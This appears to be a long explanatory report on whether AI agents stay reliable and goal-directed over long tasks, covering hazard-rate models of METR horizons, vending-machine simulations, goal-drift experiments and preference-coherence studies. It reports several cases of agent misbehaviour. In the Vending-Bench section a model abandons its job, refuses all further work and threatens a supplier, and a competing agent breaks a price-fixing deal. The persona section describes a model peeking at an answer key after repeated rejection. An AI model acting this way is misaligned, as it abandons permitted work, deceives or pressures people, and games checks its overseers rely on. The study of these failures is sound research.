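The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a very simple shape. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that an agent's *hazard rate*, its chance of failing in the next stretch of a task given no failure so far, stays the same throughout. If the chance of failing in each minute of human working time is r, the agent gets through t minutes with probability (1 − r)^t. Let h be the length at which this probability is one half. Then (1 − r)^h = 1/2, so 1 − r = 2^(−1/h), and

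S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon as the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

The same formula gives the other horizons. Setting 2^(−t/h) to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of t = h × log₂(1.25), or about 0.32 of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about 1/7 of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about 1/70, and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700.

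Ord judged that this curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as the logistic curve, using one adjustable number instead of two. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them means failing the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. On this model, an agent that has completed nine hours' worth of work without failing is as likely to fail in the tenth as it was in the first.

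The model also explains why the 50% and 80% horizons grew at the same pace in the original study, with doubling times of 212 and 213 days. If developers halve the hazard rate at every point in a task, every horizon doubles. Ord notes that this holds whatever the shape of the curve, and that the only way to lengthen all horizons by the same factor is to lower the hazard by that factor throughout the task.

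### Why Ord changed his mind

In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant hazard rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, a standard curve in the study of survival times. It has a second number, k, which lets the hazard change as the task goes on. In terms of the 50% horizon, the curve is

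S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's earlier formula. The hazard rises during a task if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimate of k was significantly below 1 for every model and usually close to 0.6. At that value, the hazard ten hours into a task is 40 per cent of what it was after one hour.

As models improved, their hazard fell at all points in a task, but k changed little. For people, k was about 0.37, so a person with the same 50% horizon as a model would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. But Ord had pointed out in his first essay that a curve that pools people of different ability will show a falling hazard even if each person's hazard is constant.

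Here is what the two shapes imply for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, like Opus 4.6:

| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |
| 80% horizon | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Success on a 24-hour task | 25% | 35% |
| Success on a 48-hour task | 6% | 20% |

The agent with the falling hazard has a wider gap between its 50% and 80% horizons, but it does better on the longest tasks. A wide gap is therefore weak evidence that an agent becomes incoherent over long tasks. It means that the agent fails surprisingly often at short tasks, given how many long ones it can do.

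METR's own 80% horizons lie between the two predictions. The o3 and GPT-5 values below are METR's, as quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. The first three rows use the older pool of tasks.

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
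| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at most 0.19 |

A constant hazard would give a ratio of 0.32 in the last column, and a k of 0.6 would give 0.15. The measured ratios correspond to a k of 0.83 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.74 for o3, 0.67 for GPT-5 and at most 0.69 for Mythos Preview. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and METR takes both horizons from one fitted curve, so any error in the curve's slope affects the ratio.

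Ord's result for Claude Opus 4.5 should make us wary of such readings. The model had a very long 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, so he was sure that its k would be closer to the human value. The fit instead gave it an ordinary k and an overall hazard as low as a person's. He is "pretty puzzled" and suspects that the data for any single model are too noisy.

Agents can become reliable without any change in k, so a stable k doesn't show that incoherence will last. If k stays fixed while the overall hazard keeps falling, the 99% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon but reaches any given task length later. If the hazard is constant throughout a task (k = 1), the lag is about six doublings, or two years at one doubling every four months. If k is 0.6, the lag is about ten doublings, or nearly three and a half years, and agents would do twelve-hour tasks with 99% reliability around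 the middle of 2029, if the trend lasted that long.

That date also depends on a part of the curve that nobody has measured. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but the two differ greatly for very short and very long tasks. Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic curve's. If that ratio held for the twelve-hour agent, its 99% horizon would be 37 seconds on the Weibull and about 12 minutes on the logistic curve. Ord slightly favours the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, and he calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

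METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Broken tasks would also distort the result. If one task in fifty has a faulty test that no solution can pass, even a perfect agent will score only 98%. METR expects the higher-reliability horizons to follow a similar trend to the others, which is reasonable if k stays constant. But we can't tell from a similar trend how far behind the higher-reliability horizons are.

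### Recovery or a mixture of tasks

A falling hazard could mean that agents notice and repair their mistakes, which would be evidence of long-run coherence. But the hazard can also appear to fall because some tasks are easier than others.

Suppose an agent's hazard is constant within each task and it never recovers from an error. Half its tasks are in a programming language it handles well, where its half-life is 48 hours. The other half are in a language it handles badly, where its half-life is 3 hours. On twelve-hour tasks it succeeds 84 per cent of the time in the first language and 6 per cent in the second, which averages 45 per cent. On tasks twice as long, it succeeds 36 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent (0.45²) we'd expect if the hazard were the same for all tasks. The rate is higher because almost all the long tasks it completes are in the first language.

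A Weibull curve through those two averages has a k of about 0.4. That is below the typical model's 0.6 and close to the human value, even though this agent can't recover from any mistake. Ord described this effect in 2025 and warned that it could hide a constant hazard on each task.

METR's data can't settle the matter, because its curve relates each run's final success or failure to the length of the task and doesn't use the point at which the agent went wrong. When Hamilton's fit gives a lower hazard late in a task, that estimate comes from comparing long tasks with shorter ones.

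There is good evidence that at least part of the effect comes from mixing tasks the agent reliably completes with tasks it reliably fails. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With an even chance on each task, six runs would all have ended the same way on only about 3 per cent of tasks, so something other than length evidently decides most of the outcomes.

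This makes GPT-5 more like the store's agent that always solves the same 60 per cent of cases than the one that succeeds at random on each case. By the (2p − 1)² formula, its outcome consistency on these tasks would be at least 0.67, which is fairly high. But this also weakens the case that the agent recovers from its mistakes. An agent that is good at some tasks and bad at others will show a falling hazard whether or not it can correct itself, and METR could lower k further just by adding tasks of more varied difficulty.

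Researchers could separate the two explanations by recording when each run goes wrong, or by inserting an error halfway through a task and seeing whether the agent repairs it. Until they do, the falling hazard is weak evidence of coherence. The fall in the overall hazard from one model to the next is better evidence, though it is uncertain how much of that fall comes from knowledge.

### Horizons on real research work

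Companies have begun to publish success rates for agents on their own researchers' tasks, which are messier than METR's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam calculates from this data that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusts the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. By his comparison, the 80% horizons that people extrapolate from METR's chart for today's models are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

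Part of that gap arises because METR measures task length by the time taken by professionals who are new to the task. Naam notes that someone who knows the field might finish as much as ten times faster. Even if the full tenfold difference applied, agents would be three to four times worse on real work than the extrapolations imply. Naam attributes the rest of the gap to the messiness of real work, which is plausible, though the extrapolated horizons could also be too long.

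He also argues that progress on real work is much slower than forecast, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew slowly between June and October. Over a longer period, progress looks faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports these success rates for agents working on their own:

| Human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

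With a constant hazard, doubling the length would square the success rate, so the October figure for the longer tasks would have been about 21%, but it was 35%. A Weibull curve through the two October figures, with task lengths taken as 2.8 and 5.7 hours, has a k of about 0.44. On this curve, the 50% horizon is a little over two hours and the 80% horizon is about ten minutes, not far from Naam's 16 minutes. The March figures give a k of 0.47 and a 50% horizon of about 35 minutes.

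By this rough estimate, OpenAI's agents can do tasks almost four times as long as they could seven months earlier, with hardly any change in k. Hamilton found the same pattern in METR's data. Two points are very little data for fitting a curve, and the 80% horizon lies far outside the range they cover. Still, the estimate suggests that agents have improved about as fast on real research as on METR's tasks, though from a much lower starting point.

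The low k on this work is probably due largely to the mixture of tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them, and 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Monitoring a training run can take hours and requires steady attention to one aim, so an agent that does it well can evidently stay on a task. The low success rate at writing serving code may have more to do with missing knowledge than with an inability to keep to a plan.

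## Whether agents keep to a goal over long runs

A time horizon shows whether an agent finishes a task, but not how steadily it works. Researchers study persistence directly by giving agents either a job with no natural end or a goal that people in the simulation keep arguing against. In early 2025, every agent tested on the open-ended job eventually stalled. The best agents of 2026 keep going for much longer and resist most of the pressure, though a misleading history can still lead many of them away from their goal.

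### A vending machine run for months

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025), the founders of the AI-agent testing company Andon Labs, had language models run a simulated vending machine. Each agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds suppliers with a search engine, orders goods by email, and directs a second agent that stocks the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. None of these steps is hard, but a run can last up to 2,000 messages. The agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, though it can save notes elsewhere. Its score is its net worth at the end, including unsold stock.

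Each model had five runs. For comparison, one person with no prior knowledge of the task did the job for five hours, which covered 67 simulated days. These are some of the results:

| | Mean net worth | Worst run | Average day sales stopped | Average day context window filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | still selling at day 67 | – |
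| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 57 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned far more than the person, but in its worst run it sold nothing. In its best run, it detected that sales rise at weekends.

Most of the collapses began with the same small mistake. On the morning of the expected delivery date in a supplier's email, the agent told its helper to restock the machine. The goods were due later that day, so the helper reported an error. A person would have checked again in the afternoon. Sonnet, in its shortest run, decided that the system had failed and declared the business closed. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it wrote to the FBI to report a cybercrime and refused all further work. After a similar mistake, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages typing out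 the names of its tools instead of calling them. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, too early, and then sent the supplier daily threats, eventually demanding $30,926.50 within one second.

Haiku gave up the business but pursued its imaginary refund for weeks, so it plainly could persist. It lacked the habit of going back to check a belief on which everything else depended. Agents rarely recovered from such errors. One Gemini 2.0 Flash agent did, after announcing that its business had failed. Hundreds of messages later, it noticed the date on an old email, realized that its goods had arrived, and started selling again.

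### Did the agents run out of memory?

Backlund and Petersson conclude that a full context window doesn't explain the collapses. Across nine models, the correlation between the average day the window filled and the average day sales stopped was only 0.167, where 1 would be a perfect match.

That figure depends almost entirely on Gemini 2.0 Pro. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. Gemini 2.0 Pro's mean and worst results are identical to the cent, which suggests that its figures come from a single run. But the higher correlation doesn't show that full context windows cause collapses. An agent that uses few messages per simulated day will fill its window later and collapse later, whether or not one causes the other.

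Varying the memory of one model gives better evidence. GPT-4o mini did worse with a 60,000-token window than with a 10,000-token one. If forgetting were the main problem, the larger window should have helped. Haiku usually stopped selling more than three weeks before its window filled. The failures in the transcripts also seem to come more often from a false belief about a delivery than from a forgotten fact. So a full window may make things worse, but an agent can collapse before its window fills.

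### The newest models on a simulated year

Andon Labs later made the job longer and harder. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. A chart from a talk at the AI Engineer conference (2026) shows the test taking about 2,000 turns, compared with 75 for typical coding benchmarks.

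Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged just over $8,000, according to Futurism. In July, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, about 40 per cent more, according to TechFeed. We can't compare either figure with the 2025 results, because the rules changed. But an agent that turns $500 into $11,000 must have kept trading for much of the year, whereas every 2025 model, on average, stopped selling before its runs ended.

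An average can still hide a run that collapsed. Four runs that end with about $13,850 and one that ends with $500 also average $11,182. To a store owner, that agent would be very different from one that earns $11,182 every time.

Progress hasn't been steady, either. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls Claude Opus 4.8 a step back in performance, though it behaved more honestly than its predecessors. According to a post listed on Backlist, performance fell partly because the model coped badly with adversarial agents. The chart from the conference talk also shows Claude Fable 5 finishing behind the older Opus 4.7.

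Neither result necessarily means the newer model lost its goal. An agent that trusts a dishonest supplier may still be aiming at profit, and one that refuses to cheat gives up some income on purpose. *AutoVend* (2026), a paper on a newer business simulation, makes the general point that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. Epoch AI quotes an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year. Opus 5 made less than a fifth of that, but the shortfall could as easily come from poor bargaining as from lapses of attention.

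An agent can also seem inconsistent while keeping to one goal. In a version of the test where agents compete and can email one another, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Breaking the agreement could help it make money, which was its assigned goal. It finished first in that round, with about $7,400.

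### Claude's real shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a trial of the same kind of job with real goods and customers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It was told to make a profit and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. Anthropic thought it came close to succeeding in some ways, but the shop lost money, partly because of a discount scheme. At one point the agent told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

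Business improved in a second phase, but it's hard to say why because, according to IntuitionLabs, the companies replaced the model, the instructions, the tools and the division of roles all at once. The newer model might have kept to its goal better even in the old set-up, or the old model might have done well with the new tools. Separating the two would have taken at least one more trial, with the new model in the old set-up. According to Chen and colleagues, measuring how much of an agent's ability to do long tasks comes from the model and how much from the harness is one of the field's main unsolved problems.

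Adding a second agent as a manager did not guarantee success. Futurism describes a trial at a newspaper in which one agent ran a kiosk and another acted as chief executive. The business started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

These trials also involved more human attention than the simulations. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says the company's network of vending machines was small enough for staff to monitor almost every customer interaction by hand.

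### Pressure to change the goal

In a vending business, it is hard to tell whether an agent has given up its goal or is pursuing it badly. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, designed an experiment to distinguish the two. An agent manages the portfolio of a fictional fund, Apex Capital, with instructions either to maximize profit or to minimize the emissions of the companies it invests in. The two goals require different stocks, so every purchase shows which goal the agent is pursuing. Each step is one quarter of trading. Over time, the agent receives news articles and emails from stakeholders that favor the other goal, but nobody directly tells it to switch.

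The researchers first run the agent without pressure and record what share of its available money it puts into the right stocks. They then subtract the share it puts there under pressure. If an agent invests 80 per cent correctly without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure, its drift score is 0.2. The maximum score is 1.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini all drifted over 30 quarters. Their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the prompt simply stated that the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions. Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted most from the profit goal. But adding a few sentences telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" removed nearly all the drift.

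Some of the drift under the plainer prompt may have been reasonable. If investors write to say that they care about polluted groundwater, a human fund manager might conclude that the firm's aims have changed. The score doesn't show whether an agent lost track of its goal or was responding to what investors said they wanted.

In a harder test, the agent has to pursue profit until the fund reaches a certain size, then return to its real goal of cutting emissions and sell its polluting stocks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in any of 240 runs, even after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens, of pursuing profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from the real goal after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Across the models, failing to sell the old stocks was more common than buying the wrong new ones.

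To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the whole profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Most of the drift disappeared, so the distance between the instruction and the decision can't be the main cause. When they instead replaced the agent's own earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of replaced replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of what they seem to have done before. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, though, and the researchers call it only suggestive.

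### A bad example from another agent

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Under pressure to abandon the profit goal, every newer model stayed at or near zero drift for 30 quarters. Only GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted.

The researchers had made the prompt more explicit and changed the score, so their numbers aren't comparable with those of 2025. They compare the money currently in the right stocks, R, with the money in the wrong ones, W:

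drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (R − W) / total budget

An agent with $70 of its $100 in the right stocks scores 0.3. The new score is based on one moment rather than the sum of all past purchases, so an agent that strays and comes back can return to zero. But GPT-4o mini still drifted with the same prompt, tools and score as the others, so the difference between it and the newer models must come from the models themselves. The progress is mostly other models catching up with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had barely drifted even in the harder 2025 test.

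The newer models were instead vulnerable to drift that another model had begun. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 quarters and then had another model take over, with the whole record in its context window. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning typically recognized the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. When the record also contained a change of goal after 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 recovered fully. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the old ones.

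The wording of the prompt explains part of this. GPT-5-mini recovered consistently only when the instructions stated explicitly that its budget included the stocks it already held. Under the vaguer instructions, it may have understood the goal but misunderstood the budget rule.

Results also depended on the setting. In a second simulation, agents ordered the queue in an emergency room and were scored on how many pairs of patients were in the wrong order. Most models recovered from GPT-4o mini's bad example. The researchers suggest this is because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but they used only five random seeds in this setting. Both simulations gave the agent a clear choice between two goals, which real work seldom offers.

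An agent that works for days builds up a long record, and other agents may add to it. These results suggest that a newer model will usually keep to its goal while the record is sound, but that some models won't correct the record once it contains a long series of mistakes.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Even a short conversation can make a model less reliable. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions for tasks such as writing code into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one turn at a time. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was 39 per cent lower on average than when the model received the full instructions at once.

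They ran each task repeatedly and separated *aptitude*, the score a model reaches in its best runs (the 90th percentile), from *unreliability*, the gap between its best and worst runs (the 90th and 10th percentiles). Aptitude fell by roughly 15 per cent while unreliability more than doubled, so scores fell much more in the worst runs than in the best. For example, after changes of that size, a model that had scored 90 in its good runs and 65 in its bad ones would score about 77 and 24.

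The models did almost as well when they received all the pieces in one message, so splitting the instruction wasn't harmful in itself. They did worse when the pieces came in separate messages because they answered too soon. A model would guess at the missing details, propose a full solution, and keep to it even as later messages contradicted the guess. The vending agents made a similar mistake when they assumed their goods had arrived. Repeating the earlier instructions at each turn, which a scaffold could do automatically, recovered only part of the loss.

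All 15 models are from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the drop may be out of date. The distinction between aptitude and unreliability is still useful. A model that has lost aptitude can't do the task in that form, whereas an unreliable model can but often doesn't. Proponents of the closing-gap view expect training to remove this kind of unreliability.

### Changes of persona

An agent may also keep to its task while its character changes. Developers train a model to play a default character, usually a helpful assistant. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that found this character drifts over long conversations and long agent sessions. It also cites Lu and colleagues (2026), who found that models comply more readily with harmful requests the further they are from their default character.

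In their own experiment, they repeatedly rejected the answers of Google's Gemma 3 27B, without giving it a new goal or any other reason to misbehave. The model expressed more frustration and became more likely to break rules. The share of cases in which it looked at an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. An agent that faces many setbacks over a long run might cut corners in the same way, even if its instructions remain in its context.

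Fine-tuning the model on its own narrated solutions reduced the effect. Given the same history of rejection, it showed less frustration and broke fewer rules, so the improvement was in the model itself. But the results come from a single model that is now old, and Jhaveri and colleagues call them preliminary. They expect characters to become more stable, partly because developers train for stability directly and partly because long tasks reward a steady response to failure.

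### Obedience or a goal of the agent's own

In all these experiments, someone else gives the agent its goal. A sceptic can therefore accept that agents have become steadier but argue that they are just obeying the text in their context windows. Arike and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only goals given in a prompt, and they recommend that others study goals that models acquire in training.

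One of Menon and colleagues' tests supports the sceptic. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 quarters, the researchers rewrote its original instructions, without announcing the change, to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal at once. An agent that had come to want profit for its own sake would have had a reason to resist.

Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. Sonnet usually switched when it had extended reasoning, so without it the model more likely missed the change or copied its own earlier trades than was attached to the old goal.

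The emergency-room simulation shows more clearly why a low drift score isn't evidence of an agent's own aims. The assigned goal is to treat insured patients first, and the pressure comes from critically ill patients, who each have a 20 per cent chance of dying at every step. An agent that cared about saving lives would move them up the queue and get a high drift score for it.

Still, some of the agents' behaviour didn't come from the prompt. Arike and colleagues found that pressure worked best when it appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, dispositions that developers train into assistants. An email explaining how a change of strategy would help pension funds had more effect on the agents than a blunt demand. These dispositions are closer to being the agent's own, because they persist from one assignment to the next. But a strong disposition to be helpful can also make it easier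 to persuade an agent to abandon its goal.

The objection matters less if the worry is what an agent might do within one run, because a goal in the context window can guide thousands of actions no matter who put it there. Menon and colleagues note that agents' failure to hold a goal over long contexts currently limits the risk of deception, and that agents which resist drift might also resist correction. Their reversal test is mildly reassuring about correction, because GPT-5.1, which best resisted drift, also accepted its new instructions immediately.

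## Whether models have stable preferences across prompts

In the fund and emergency-room simulations, the agent's goal came from its prompt. If a model only plays whatever character its prompt suggests, it may have no preferences beyond those the prompt's wording brings out. Researchers test this by giving a model no goal and asking it to choose between outcomes. They then check whether its choices fit one ranking, and whether that ranking stays the same when the wording changes.

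### Fitting a ranking to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ran the test that several later studies build on or dispute. They wrote 500 short outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". In each prompt, they showed a model two outcomes and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times at temperature 1, and they also swapped the order of the options.

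They then looked for a set of scores that would explain the answers. Each outcome x has a score that varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ_x, with variance σ_x². The model picks whichever outcome has the higher score at that moment, so

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 as its input grows. Suppose a card refund has an average of 1.0 and store credit 0.4, each with a variance of 0.5. The formula gives Φ(0.6), so the model should pick the refund about 73 per cent of the time. A computer adjusts all the averages and variances until the predicted percentages come as close as possible to the observed ones. If the choices follow a ranking, the scores should also predict choices that the computer hasn't seen.

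A cycle like the refund agent's, among a refund, credit and a replacement, violates transitivity. Three options make three pairs, so there are eight possible sets of choices, two of which are cycles. A model that chose at random within each pair would therefore produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models and found that the rate fell below 1 per cent for the largest. The scores also predicted unseen choices better in larger models.

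They repeated the test on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in six other languages (including Arabic), with typos, with new labels for the options, and after long logs of coding work. The rankings hardly changed, so they can't come only from the wording of a particular prompt.

### When the format decides

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found much less stability. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number, often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. In a second test, models compared cover letters for technology jobs, and some of their preferences changed substantially when they had to give reasons before a rating.

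Both results can be right, because a correlation across 500 outcomes depends mostly on the large differences between them. The outcomes include a free kayak and an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. A model can rank those two the same way in every language and still switch between answering "very important" and "rather important".

Context can also change a choice for good reasons. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to pick a premium product when the prompt suggested the purchase was for pleasure instead of practical use. Someone buying a special treat has a reason to pay more. The average model also picked the premium product 36 per cent more often when the money came from a gift card instead of a checking account. That is harder to justify, though people are prone to similar effects.

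The sharpest dispute is about how models value human lives. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues let the model answer "no preference", and it did so for every pair of countries. When they removed that option, a ranking of countries reappeared. The ranking could still be meaningful, since a person who values all lives equally might also lean one way when forced to choose. But because it appeared only when the model had to choose, it is a poor guide to how an agent would act when free not to.

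### What averaging over orders hides

When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o either $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. They averaged the two orders, got an even split, and took this to mean that the model was indifferent. Their best evidence is that GPT-4o chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. They also point out that averaging made the fitted scores more accurate, but this is weaker evidence. Their scoring formula has no term for position, so removing the influence of position should improve the fit whatever caused that influence.

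Averaging a model's answers can produce a consistent ranking even if the individual answers are inconsistent. Suppose an agent ranks a refund above credit and credit above a replacement, but tends to pick whichever option comes first. It picks the first option 90 per cent of the time when that option ranks higher, and 70 per cent of the time when it ranks lower. Averaged over both orders, it picks the higher-ranked option 60 per cent of the time, so one ranking predicts the majority choice for every pair.

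If each question is asked once, with credit listed before the refund, the replacement before credit, and the refund before the replacement, the agent picks the first option all three times with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 44 per cent. Those three answers form a cycle. The ranking correctly describes a tendency over many prompts, but an agent that handles Mei Davis's case sees the options in one order and acts once. Mazeika and colleagues report that order effects become rare in larger models, so the order should matter mainly for small models and close choices.

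A model that answers "A" in both orders could also have a preferential gap, like the one between Thornley's Fabergé egg and wedding album, rather than being indifferent. An indifferent model should take $3,001 over the car in both orders, while a model with a gap might keep answering "A". A test that changes the sum by thousands of dollars can't distinguish the two.

### Better and worse versions of one option

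A ranking of a fixed list may not extend to new options. If an agent prefers a refund to credit, and a refund plus $5 to the refund alone, it should also prefer the refund plus $5 to credit. If it chooses the credit instead, its preferences form a cycle, but nobody will notice if the list leaves out the refund plus $5.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, looked for such reversals. They took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had a model write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. Each version then competed against the same 30 statements, 20 times per pair. A series of seven versions passes against a statement if its win rate never falls as the versions get better. These are the shares of series that passed for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4:

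| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, because one small dip fails a series. If dips were independent and equally likely at each of the six steps, a pass rate of 58.6 per cent would mean a dip at only about one step in twelve. Still, reasoning helped at every size, and the largest model did worse than the middle one. The second result is compatible with the trend Mazeika and colleagues found, because their models started at half a billion weights, and size may help a great deal at first and then stop helping.

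Amounts of money are harder to keep consistent than rankings. Suppose a shopping agent uses a model to estimate what its user would pay, and the estimates are $30 for one item and $20 for another. The model's estimate of what the user would pay to swap the second item for the first should then be $10. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found that no single utility function could faithfully reproduce such estimates. They are estimates of a person's preferences, not the model's own, but an agent acting for that person would rely on them.

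### Consistent because it commits to nothing

A model that answers "no preference" every time never produces a cycle. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, showed how much this can distort a comparison, using logic questions. They asked small models whether some premises prove a statement, and separately whether the premises prove its opposite. If p and q are the probabilities of answering "yes" to the two questions, then

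contradiction = max(0, p + q − 1)

commitment = p + q

A model with p = 0.9 and q = 0.8 has a contradiction score of 0.7. A model with p = q = 0.05 has a perfect score of 0, but its commitment is only 0.1 because it almost never answers that anything follows.

Qwen2.5-3B had by far the lowest average contradiction of the four models in the main test, at 0.025, but it gave a decisive answer to only 7.4 per cent of the 204 questions. TinyLlama gave decisive answers to 79 per cent and had a positive contradiction score on every question. Mohammad and Hasan therefore recommend reporting commitment (the share of questions with a decisive answer) and the accuracy of those answers alongside any contradiction score.

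Low commitment is sometimes correct, because the premises may prove neither the statement nor its opposite. But Qwen2.5-3B declined to commit more than 90% of the time whether the right answer was true, false or uncertain, so its low commitment was not just a response to unsettled cases. These models have at most about 3 billion weights, and larger ones may behave differently.

Preferences have no answer key, but similar checks are possible. The pass rate that Ajayi and colleagues report has the same loophole, because a model that always answered "A" would give every version of an outcome a win rate of 50 per cent, and win rates that stay the same across versions count as a pass. They also asked models to choose directly between better and worse versions of the same outcome, a test on which a model that always answered "A" would score only 50 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues' largest models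 were both the most consistent and the most decisive, so indifference doesn't explain their consistency.

### From choices to work

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether preference rankings influence how well a model works. They first fitted rankings in four areas, including government policies and lives saved in different countries, for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. On average, the rankings correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices that had not been used to fit them.

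The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translated Chinese texts. The prompt presented each task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models judged the entries without seeing the promise.

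Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could write better entries, because those written after a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8 per cent of the time against those written without one. The sponsor also affected their work. When the sponsor would fund something harmful, their entries won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries with no sponsor.

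Zhou and Ackerman also found that models did no better work for a preferred outcome than for no outcome at all. This helps answer the objection that many of the low-ranked outcomes were still good, and that a writer who would rather save lives in one country than another might do her best for either. Developers had probably trained the models to avoid the harmful causes, so trained dispositions, but not fitted rankings, seem to affect the work.

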